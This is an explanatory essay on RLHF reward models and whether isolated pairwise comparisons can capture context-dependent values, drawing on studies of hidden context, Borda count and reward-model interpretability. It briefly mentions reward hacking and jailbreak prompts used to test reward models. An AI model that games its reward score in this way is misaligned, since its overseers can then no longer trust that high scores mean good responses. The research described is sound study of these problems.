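# Can Context-Dependent Values Be Learned from Isolated Pairwise Comparisons?

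## How reward models learn from pairs, and what it means for a value to depend on context

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on people's judgements of its responses. Developers show a person two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They collect many thousands of these pairwise comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly.

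Developers expect pairwise comparisons to teach a model when to be frank, how much to reassure and what to refuse, as well as how to be accurate and write well. People's judgments about frankness, reassurance and refusal usually depend on the circumstances, but a comparison records only which response someone preferred. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn context-dependent values from this data.

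### Why developers ask for comparisons

The main reason to ask people for comparisons rather than scores out of ten is that they can give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

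Another test used computer-generated feedback instead of human feedback. On the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a good deal, training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores. On the Atari games, neither was reliably ahead. The argument for comparisons was therefore mostly that they are easy for people to answer and easy for models to fit, not that a comparison carries more information than two good scores.

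Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, notes in *Lecture 8* that language model developers also use preferences when there is no right answer to check against, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

### The pipeline

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts (the requests that users type in), then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

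Next, the contractors ranked the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst. To save labour, the team showed them four to nine responses at once and then split each ranking into all its pairs, so that four responses gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. The record for each pair contained the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

The team then fitted the reward model. They took the imitation-trained language model, removed the final layer that predicts the next word, and had the network output one number instead. To connect that number to people's choices they used the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

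$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, the predicted chance that an annotator (the person making the comparison) prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, 88% if A scores 2 points higher, and 95% if A scores 3 points higher. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

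Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt *x* with a winning response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a losing response *y*<sub>l</sub>, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the winner 1 point below, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. Many binary choices can together yield a graded score. For example, when 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the average loss for that pair is lowest when A scores almost exactly 1 point above B.

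The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Comparisons within one prompt therefore carry no direct information about whether its best reply is better or worse than the best reply to another prompt. The formula also forces the preferences into a single consistent scale. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, and 88% of annotators should prefer A to C. Real annotators' preferences may not fit this scale. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when they do not, training still finds the closest approximation to the recorded preference rates that a single score can express. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of the same course, calls the Bradley–Terry model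 "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

In the last step the language model writes responses to new prompts, about 31,000 of them in InstructGPT's case, with no human labels at all. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity that the language model learns to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

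Here π is the language model being trained, π<sub>0</sub> is the imitation-trained model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as π drifts from π<sub>0</sub>. The penalty is included because a language model trained hard to raise a score will find responses that score well but are not good. No person judges the responses at this stage, so training cannot pick up anything the score misses.

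Annotators often give more than a bare choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), they chose on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add an explanation. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes annotators who scored each response from 1 to 5 and could then label common kinds of failure before giving a preference, with ties allowed. The developers used those answers to rank models against one another. For training, though, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 had an extra term in the loss for how strongly annotators preferred the winner, but Llama 3 dropped it because the gains had faded at scale. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that they could not compare two clips, then left those pairs out of the data. The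 training data is therefore sparse in large part because of what developers choose to keep.

### What is missing from an isolated comparison

A reward model scores each response in context. Its input contains the whole prompt and any earlier conversation that the developers include, so anything the user wrote there can affect the score. The model can score a frank reply above a gentle one for one prompt and do the reverse for the next, and the Bradley–Terry formula allows this. Training also fits all the pairs together, so the reward model can learn patterns that no single pair shows.

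Each judgement is isolated because the record does not include the annotator's reason, what the annotator assumed about the user, or how the annotator thinks similar cases should be judged. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the judgement but never reaches the reward model "hidden context".

The contractors who compared responses for InstructGPT had not written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what each user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and acknowledged that these guesses could differ from what the user meant. For a time the contractors also marked responses as potentially harmful, but the team stopped this because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. An annotator choosing the better of two whole responses presumably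 still speculates a little, but the data record only the choice.

Even the same person can judge the same pair differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, but 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better, which is not far above chance. These numbers are rough because there were only ten participants. Some of the reversals were probably carelessness, and some may have come from picturing the user differently the second time, but the Bradley–Terry model treats both as noise.

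### Four things a judgement can depend on

Suppose a user asks an assistant for its opinion of a short poem about a grandmother's garden, and the assistant writes two replies. The blunt reply says that the rhymes are forced and that the second half repeats the first and should be cut. The gentle reply praises the image of the garden gate and suggests that a shorter second half would give it more room. Both replies are true and address the weak second half, but the gentle one leaves out the rhymes. An annotator prefers the gentle reply, and the comparison is added to the data with that reply as the winner. Saying that the better reply "depends on context" could mean at least four different things here.

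The better reply can depend on facts about the situation that the prompt leaves out. The user may be a child, a bereaved grandson who will read the poem at a funeral tomorrow, or a poet about to send it to a magazine. The gentle reply suits the first two, but the blunt one might serve the poet better. The annotator has to guess who the user is, so two annotators who agree completely about how to treat children and poets can still choose differently. For this reason, *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the judgement into two steps, first choosing a context and then comparing the responses within it.

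A person's preference between two options can depend on what else is on offer. An annotator comparing feedback on a poem might want frank criticism but never pick the harshest reply available. Given a blunt reply and a gentle one, this annotator picks the gentle one. If a third reply tells the writer to give up poetry, the blunt reply is no longer the harshest, so the annotator ranks it first. Economists would traditionally call this reversal inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that judging whether choices are consistent requires looking beyond them to the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The standard illustration is a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take that same apple if there were another beside it.

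Some philosophers answer that the options in such cases are badly described. They argue that taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, and that the inconsistency disappears once the description includes that fact. They may well be right, but reward-model data usually omit such facts. For example, InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine responses together, and the team then split each ranking into pairs that left out the other responses. Language models used as annotators may also be sensitive to which other responses are shown. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) proposes testing this by keeping responses A and B in the same positions, replacing a third response, C, with a fourth, D, and checking whether the preference between A and B reverses.

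**How other cases are treated.** The annotator may think that poems of the same quality deserve equally frank replies, whoever wrote them. Then the right reply to this user depends on how the assistant replies to everyone else. If it is gentle with all beginners, it should be gentle here, but if it is blunt with everyone except users who mention a bereavement, the annotator may want a reason for the exception. Similarly, the writer learns something from praise for the garden gate only if the assistant does not praise every poem it gets.

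Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, define a decision rule as a function that assigns an output to every possible input. In a pairwise comparison, an annotator chooses between two outputs for a single input. Some values are separable, meaning that how they apply to one case does not depend on what the rule does in others. Other values, such as equal treatment or not letting harm fall disproportionately on one group, concern the rule as a whole. An annotator who holds such a value and has to judge a single pair must either guess what the rule will do in other cases or set the value aside.

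Three annotators might choose the gentle reply for different reasons. One might find it kinder, another might think "forced" is unfair to the rhymes and the gentle reply is therefore more accurate, and the third might think it treats the writer as someone capable of revising. The data contain three identical records, with no trace of these reasons. The reasons matter when the model scores a new case. If a user asks about a business plan with a fatal flaw, the annotator who cared about accuracy may want a blunt answer, while the one who cared about kindness might still want a soft one, or might think a soft answer would not be kind here.

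That last hesitation is typical of what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "kind", "honest" and "tactful", which both describe and evaluate. People decide whether one of these concepts applies partly by considering the others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with the thin concept of preference, which ranks two options without specifying the reason for the ranking. A related idea, holism of reasons, is that a feature such as gentleness can count in favour of a reply in one case and against it in another.

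These four kinds of dependence need different remedies. Developers can add a missing fact about the user to the prompt, and they can record the full list of options with each choice. It is much less clear what they could add to a single prompt to convey how the assistant treats everyone else, or what the annotator understands by kindness.

### Evidence about values, and the goal of training

Disputes about preferences in AI often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a learner can work out what people value from the responses they pick in comparisons. The second is whether an assistant should do whatever people would prefer it to do.

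Whether the poet's preference is the right goal is a separate question from whether annotators' comparisons are good evidence. Someone could think the assistant should give the poet exactly the reply the poet would choose, yet distrust the comparisons because a hired annotator who has never met the poet made them in a hurry. It is also possible to think the poet's preference is a poor goal, since the poet might well choose flattery, and still regard careful annotators' choices as excellent evidence of what a good critic would write.

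Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much of current practice already fits the second pattern, even if developers describe it differently. Developers commonly ask annotators how well a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and seldom ask what they would enjoy receiving. On this reading, the standard is the target, and the model learns to approximate it from the preferences. This reading does not fit every dataset. For example, the instructions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

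Someone can therefore object to preferences as a goal and still accept comparisons as evidence. Whether context-dependent values can be learned from isolated pairs is a question about evidence, and researchers give three broad answers. The first is that comparisons are enough, because a capable model given many varied pairs will learn from the choices how judgments change with the circumstances. The second is that comparisons can be enough if each one states the context in which the annotator judged. The third is that bare preferences leave out the content of values, so a learner also needs people's reasons and the concepts they reason with.

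## The case that comparisons are enough

The most optimistic view is that developers don't need annotators' reasons, because a capable model can infer the same information from enough choices. The argument rests on three claims: a reward model's score can depend on everything in the prompt, people choose well even when they explain their choices badly, and the language model inside the reward model already has concepts such as kindness and honesty before it is trained on comparisons.

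### The argument

A reward model reads the whole prompt, so it can score the gentle reply to the garden poem higher if the user mentions a funeral, and the blunt one higher if the user mentions a magazine. Holism of reasons is therefore not an obstacle in itself. It rules out assigning fixed points for gentleness and accuracy, but a neural network can let the value of gentleness depend on everything else in its input.

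One argument for comparisons is that people can recognise a good response without being able to define one. Nobody had to define a backflip for Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot, because the people comparing the clips could recognise one. People's reasons are harder to collect than their comparisons, and perhaps harder to trust. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators' written explanations as often brief or noisy, and cites older psychology research which found that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately.

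Little direct evidence supports this claim. Pukdee and colleagues state that comparing is often far easier than giving calibrated scores, but they assume this and do not test it. Christiano and colleagues' evidence comes from robots and video games. Neither paper shows that people compare two tactful replies more reliably than they could score or explain them.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about concepts. A learner that started with no concepts would have to learn what kindness is from the pairs alone, and ten thousand pairs would teach it little. A reward model starts as a language model, trained on novels, advice columns, obituaries and arguments about whether white lies are kind. To predict such text well, it presumably has to represent how kindness relates to honesty, respect and harm. The labels then only need to indicate which of these concepts the annotators were applying.

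An annotator might prefer the gentle reply when a user shares a poem and the blunt reply when a user shares a business plan with a fatal flaw. A model with no concepts would treat these preferences as unrelated facts, but one that already distinguishes hurting someone's feelings from letting them lose their savings could find one idea that fits both. On this argument, it does not matter that preferences leave out the content of thick concepts, because the model learns that content from text.

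### When a fitted score recovers the preferences

Even a model with the right concepts has to express its verdict as one number per response. Pukdee and colleagues work out when that is possible. They start from the preference rates in the data, meaning how often *y* wins when annotators compare it with *y′* for a given prompt. Call this rate *ω*. A Bradley–Terry score can reproduce the rates if and only if, for each prompt, every response has some positive number *h* such that

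$$\frac{\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)}{1 - \omega(y \succ y' \mid x)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}$$

The left-hand side is the odds that *y* beats *y′*. The condition therefore requires each response to have a fixed strength for that prompt, regardless of which response it is compared with. The score is the logarithm of that strength.

One way of collecting data guarantees this. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winning responses come from one source and the losing responses from another, and that which winner appears has nothing to do with which loser appears beside it. A Bradley–Terry score then fits exactly, and it equals

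$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where *p*<sub>+</sub> is how often the response turns up among the winners and *p*<sub>−</sub> how often it turns up among the losers. Developers can arrange this by generating good and bad responses separately. If they make the winner by editing the loser, the two are no longer independent and the model may not fit.

When the condition holds and the network is flexible enough to express the right scores, then with unlimited data the fitted score reproduces the preference rate for essentially every pair in the data. This supports the optimistic view, because the condition applies to each prompt separately and so allows rankings to reverse from one prompt to the next. But the guarantee covers only preferences between responses that someone compared, and it does not establish whether those preferences reflect the value that the developers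 wanted.

If no fixed strengths exist, training still finds the closest fit. Pukdee and colleagues measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and each pair counts in proportion to how often annotators compared it. Where the scores are free to take any value, their derivation implies that the best fit satisfies, for every response *y*,

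$$\sum_{y'} w(y,y')\,\big[\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) - \omega(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] = 0$$

*ω* is again the recorded preference rate, and *w* is how often the two responses are compared. So the fit matches each response's overall win rate, even when it gets individual comparisons wrong.

Fitting a single score to each reply can lose information when preferences are cyclic (or intransitive). Suppose three annotators judge a blunt, a gentle and a humorous reply to the poem. Ana ranks them blunt, gentle, humorous. Ben ranks them gentle, humorous, blunt, and Chloe ranks them humorous, blunt, gentle. Each annotator is consistent, yet two out of three prefer blunt to gentle, two out of three prefer gentle to humorous, and two out of three prefer humorous to blunt. If annotators compare each pair equally often, every reply wins half its comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same score. It then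 predicts that each reply in a pair will win 50% of the time, when one of them actually wins 67%. The scores would be the same if the annotators could not tell the replies apart. One person could also produce a cycle by judging the first pair on accuracy, the second on kindness and the third on length.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 16 artificial items. They began with preferences that fit a Bradley–Terry score, then added up to 20 three-way cycles per prompt without changing any item's overall win rate. After 131,072 comparisons, training recovered the underlying scores about as well with the cycles as without them. However, the average error in the predicted preference rates fell to 2.8 percentage points without cycles and only to 6.6 points with them, and more data would not fully close that gap. The simulation does not show how often real annotators' preferences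 cycle. If cycles come mostly from people who hold different values, they are probably most common on contested prompts, which are the ones that matter here.

With limited data, accuracy also depends on how far apart the true scores are and how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions the model must later make. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested them all on comparisons of general instruction-following. The model trained on the same kind of data matched 82.2% of the test labels, while two trained on data that emphasised safety matched 74.0% and 74.8%. What a reward model learns from one kind of comparison therefore carries over only partly to another, so the optimistic view depends on having pairs that are varied as well as numerous.

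### What trained reward models have learned

In that last experiment, the researchers left the underlying language model unchanged. Training only set the weights that turned its existing internal representation of a response into a score. It is hard to see how 10,000 pairs could have been enough unless the language model already represented much of what separates better responses from worse ones. (The test labels came from another reward model, though, so 82.2% measures agreement with a model and not with people.)

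Two studies have examined what those representations contain using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. *SparseRM* (2025) selected the features in Google's language model Gemma 2 that best separated preferred from rejected answers on a test of truthfulness. Four of the top ten concerned whether a statement is correct, with descriptions such as "negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found a feature that tracked human preference and responded to themes of privacy, respect and responsible communication. The argument from pretrained concepts predicts findings like these. However, in the second study GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from examples of text that activated each feature, so a feature described as ethical may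 respond to little more than ethical vocabulary.

An older study, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), measured what comparisons add by examining two versions of a small open reward model with 435 million parameters. The model's developers had trained the earlier version on comparisons of summaries, web-based answers and responses to instructions, and the later version on those plus 160,800 pairs that Anthropic had released for teaching helpfulness and harmlessness. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark every text in Anthropic's pairs for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward.

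In the earlier version, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one whose other features were the same. In the later version, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence shrank from 1.40 points to 0.81. The swing of nearly 3 points for harmlessness is substantial, given that the later version's rewards ran from about −8.5 to 6.2, and it went in the direction the developers intended.

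The reward model fit individual choices much less closely. The share of pairs in which it scored the human's choice higher rose from 57% to 74%. In the other 26%, it scored the rejected text higher, even though it had trained on those pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had scored the human's choice higher and the later version did not.

When the reward model and the human disagreed, GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the reward model. Among pairs it judged to differ, it agreed with the human 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model did, and only 34% of the time when neither did. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two systems share a representation of helpfulness and harmlessness, perhaps from their pretraining, but the researchers could not test this because they had no access to the pretraining data.

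If they are right, pretrained concepts protected the reward model from bad labels when the human choices were careless, but also overrode the information the comparison was supposed to supply when the annotator had noticed something about the case that both systems missed. Carelessness or near-ties probably explain a good part of the 26%, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness within 73% of the pairs. The reward model was also tiny by later standards, so the figure is a poor guide to current reward models.

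The reward model was also sensitive to tone. When the researchers had another language model reword a sample of the texts without changing their meaning, agreement with the human choices dropped from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new mismatch rose by about 13% when the rewording made the preferred text less positive.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested larger models on questions about value. They asked ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. A token is a word or a piece of one, and each vocabulary held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

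When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words generally scored higher than positive ones, the reverse of the pattern when they asked for the best thing. This is the simplest kind of context-dependence, and it shows that the first claim in the argument holds in practice as well as in theory.

The models agreed much less about what is great. One ranked "LOVE" first, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The base language model helped explain such differences, even after the researchers controlled for how the reward models ranked on a standard benchmark. Pretrained concepts evidently carry over into the reward, along with the quirks of the base model.

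More worryingly, some models gave words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", some of their lowest scores, even though the question was positive. A search for one model's lowest-scoring short answers found "Jews" both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe. Presumably the annotators were rejecting hostility towards a group, and the reward model learned to give low scores to any mention of the group.

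They also compared the models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The rank correlation between a model and the human ranking averaged 0.29, so the two put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order. The correlation between two models averaged 0.55, or roughly 78% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" came around 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models.

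This comparison is weak evidence that reward models have the wrong values. The website's users were volunteers who may not be representative, they saw pictures, and they answered a slightly different question, which item they ranked higher. Movva and colleagues add that it is unclear how scores for single words carry over to ordinary prompts. The comparison is better evidence that preference data collected for similar purposes does not lead every model to the same concepts.

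### Recovering principles from choices

If choices pick out concepts, we should be able to infer the concepts from the choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to do this, stating the results in plain English. Given a set of comparisons, they look for the short list of principles, or constitution, that best allows a language model to reproduce the choices.

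Their method shows a language model each pair with its winner and asks for principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. The method discards principles that seldom apply or that predict more choices incorrectly than correctly, and the best of those left form the constitution.

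The principles recovered from 30 artificial pairs, which favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry, often came close to the real ones. A harder test used human comparisons with the labels reversed, so that the worse response counted as the winner. Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from 65 of these pairs and tested them on 65 new ones. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels when given the principles, compared with 27% without them. The 65 bare comparisons were therefore enough to convey a preference opposed to the model's own.

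When the labels weren't reversed, the principles made almost no difference, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the human choices without seeing any examples. This agreement gives some support to the argument from pretrained concepts, but it can't all be credited to what GPT-4o learned from ordinary text, because the model had also been trained on human preferences that were probably much like the ones in the test.

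Findeis and colleagues caution that several different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well, that a short list inevitably simplifies how people decided, and that the method cannot show that annotators had any of the principles in mind. Some constitutions recovered from ordinary human labels favoured verbose or redundant responses, which few annotators would defend as a principle.

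Movva and colleagues worked from the data without asking a language model to guess at reasons. For each pair of responses, they took the difference between numerical summaries of the two and used a sparse autoencoder to express it in terms of 32 features, about four of which applied to any one pair. They did this for seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Predictions from these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

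Annotators had also explained their choices for some of the pairs, but the method never saw these explanations. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the features active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Thousands of comparisons together therefore contain traces of the reasons people commonly have, even though no single comparison shows the annotator's reason.

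Comparisons do not always show when a reason applies. In one dataset, Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The annotators were applying an ordinary standard of relevance, not expressing a dislike of environmentalism, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could learn from their choices to penalise sustainability even on prompts where it matters. Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk and do not show that a reward model has done it.

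When Movva and colleagues added the prompt to their numerical summaries, their predictions of annotators' choices did not improve. They suspect that the responses already revealed the relevant details, as when a reply begins by mentioning the user's budget. That may be right, and their summaries are coarse. Still, if a reward model can do well on its training pairs while making little use of the prompt, training does little to teach it how judgements change with the prompt, even if its scores can depend on all of it.

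The evidence supports part of the argument from pretrained concepts. Comparisons seem to work largely by picking out concepts that the language model already has, and they can do so with few examples. But they pick out whichever concept best predicts the choices, which may not be the one the annotators had in mind. If hostility to a group and mention of the group usually occur together, or irrelevance and sustainability do, the choices alone may not distinguish them.

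A defender can answer that more comparisons, chosen to distinguish the two concepts, would solve the problem. This works when somebody knows which concepts a model might confuse. For example, Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Reversing the labels on 1,000 such pairs raised a reward model's score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% without harming its other abilities. Changing a small number of comparisons had a large effect, but the researchers had to decide for themselves which labels were wrong because they could not learn that from the comparisons.

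### Asking when a preference is unclear

The argument from pretrained concepts is weakest where human text has no suitable concept yet. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised this in a question to Brian Christian, who later led the study of single-word answers. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *A philosopher's critique of RLHF*, gives a transcript. Paul said that comparisons worked for the backflip because the people judging already knew what a backflip was. The real difficulty, in Paul's view, is with entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic or the arrival of the internet, which can invalidate earlier judgements about what is better.

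One commenter replied that this is no objection to RLHF, because developers can use RLHF to train a model to ask questions when it is confused about someone's preferences. If annotators can tell when a question is appropriate, they can reward the model for asking it. Someone responded that the model also "has to know when to be confused", but conceded that developers could in principle expose a model to many strange situations and reward it for reacting well, though they knew of no research that did this. Another commenter pointed out that sometimes several answers are acceptable and the person has not yet settled on one, so asking would prompt them to form a preference rather than report one.

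The reply is right that RLHF can reward clarifying questions. If annotators see a clarifying question beside a direct answer and prefer the question, the reward model will learn to score it higher. But annotators will prefer the question only if they notice that something is unclear. Someone who reads the request about the garden poem and immediately assumes a child wrote it has no reason to want the assistant to ask.

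Existing data may even teach the opposite. In the same Anthropic data that Revel and colleagues studied, Movva and colleagues found that responses were 7 percentage points more likely to win if they gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question. Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected were 14 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though the annotators probably only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

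The reward model's scores also can't show when to ask a clarifying question. Two replies may score about the same because they are equally good for everyone, or because half the annotators pictured a funeral and half a magazine, and each group firmly preferred a different reply. The user needs a clarifying question only in the second case, but developers can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what situation each annotator had in mind.

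## The case for stating the context in each comparison

Some researchers think the main problem with isolated comparisons is missing information, such as whether the annotator pictured a funeral or a magazine when judging the replies to the garden poem. They consider comparisons a good way to teach values, but think each one should state the situation the annotator had in mind.

There is a proof that a reward model can rank responses wrongly when the context is hidden, however much data it has. In experiments, language models also judged responses much better once they had the context.

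### What a reward model learns when the context is hidden

Training a Bradley–Terry score matches each response's overall win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what this means when annotators judge in different contexts that the reward model cannot see. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a rule best known from voting. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another option:

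$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of options, and *P* is the probability that an annotator prefers *a* to *b* when the contexts are mixed in their usual proportions.

Suppose 60% of annotators judging the garden poem imagine that a child wrote it. For the child, the gentle reply is worth 10 and the blunt reply is worth 0. The other 40% imagine a poet about to send the poem to a magazine. For the poet, the gentle reply is worth 0 and the blunt reply is worth 100. The gentle reply has an average value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the blunt reply has an average value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. But if each annotator chooses the better reply for the user they imagine, the gentle reply wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores it about 0.4 points higher than the blunt reply, and the language model learns to be gentle.

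The comparisons record which reply was better but not by how much. If the blunt reply were worth 11 to the poet instead of 100, its average value would be 4.4 and the gentle reply would be better on average, but the annotators would make the same choices. Since the same data fit both cases, no analysis of them could determine which reply has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any learning algorithm that sees only the comparisons will get the average ranking wrong for some values and contexts, even with unlimited data.

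Borda count can also differ from the majority's choice. Suppose annotators also compare a third, harsh reply, and the values are as follows.

| | Gentle | Blunt | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if a child wrote the poem (60%) | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Value if a poet wrote it (40%) | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Average value | 30 | 14 | 4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The gentle reply has the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks the blunt reply first, because everyone prefers blunt to harsh and those wins raise its total. Adding the harsh reply, which nobody ranks first, has changed which reply the reward model ranks first. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants the gentle reply to win could claim to prefer the harsh reply to the blunt one, which would lower the blunt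 reply's win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking still matches the average ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. Ordinary carelessness might be roughly like this. In the poem example, the variation is not independent, because the context that makes the gentle reply better also makes the blunt one worse.

Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them but very valuable to the minority who need it. Because most comparisons favour answers that leave it out, RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

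Average value would handle this case better, but it isn't always the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, and Borda count gives those preferences less weight. *The Sign Estimator* treats this as a distortion, arguing that standard training gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Whichever rule is better, developers who train on comparisons that omit the context get Borda count without having chosen it.

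### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, meant to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. In one version, the model outputs an average μ and a spread σ for each response, and the probability that A beats B is

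$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. A large spread pulls the prediction towards 50% even when the averages are far apart. Another version drops the bell curve and assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

They tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators had judged half the pairs by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, so a reward model trained on all the pairs had no information about which standard applied to each. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the responses explained and attributed the rest to hidden context. The bell-curve version detected the missing context without any labels for it. The responses explained 89% of the variation on the helpfulness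 data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, but 53% on the two combined.

Information about where judgements conflict can make a reward model more cautious. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and paired a safe response to each with a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. When they used the version with fixed score levels and judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, the rate fell to 13%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful response to harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

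Caution works here because a response that is terrible by one standard is usually worth avoiding, but it is less useful for the garden poem. A wide range of scores for the blunt reply shows that people disagree about it, but doesn't show whether this user is a child or a poet. A cautious model might give both a bland, inoffensive reply that doesn't help the poet. The range may not reflect different situations at all, since Siththaranjan and colleagues also count an annotator's random errors as hidden context.

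### Sorting annotators into types

Another idea is to work out which kinds of annotators produced the data, then train a separate model for each. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that this is impossible in general if each person contributes only one comparison between two responses.

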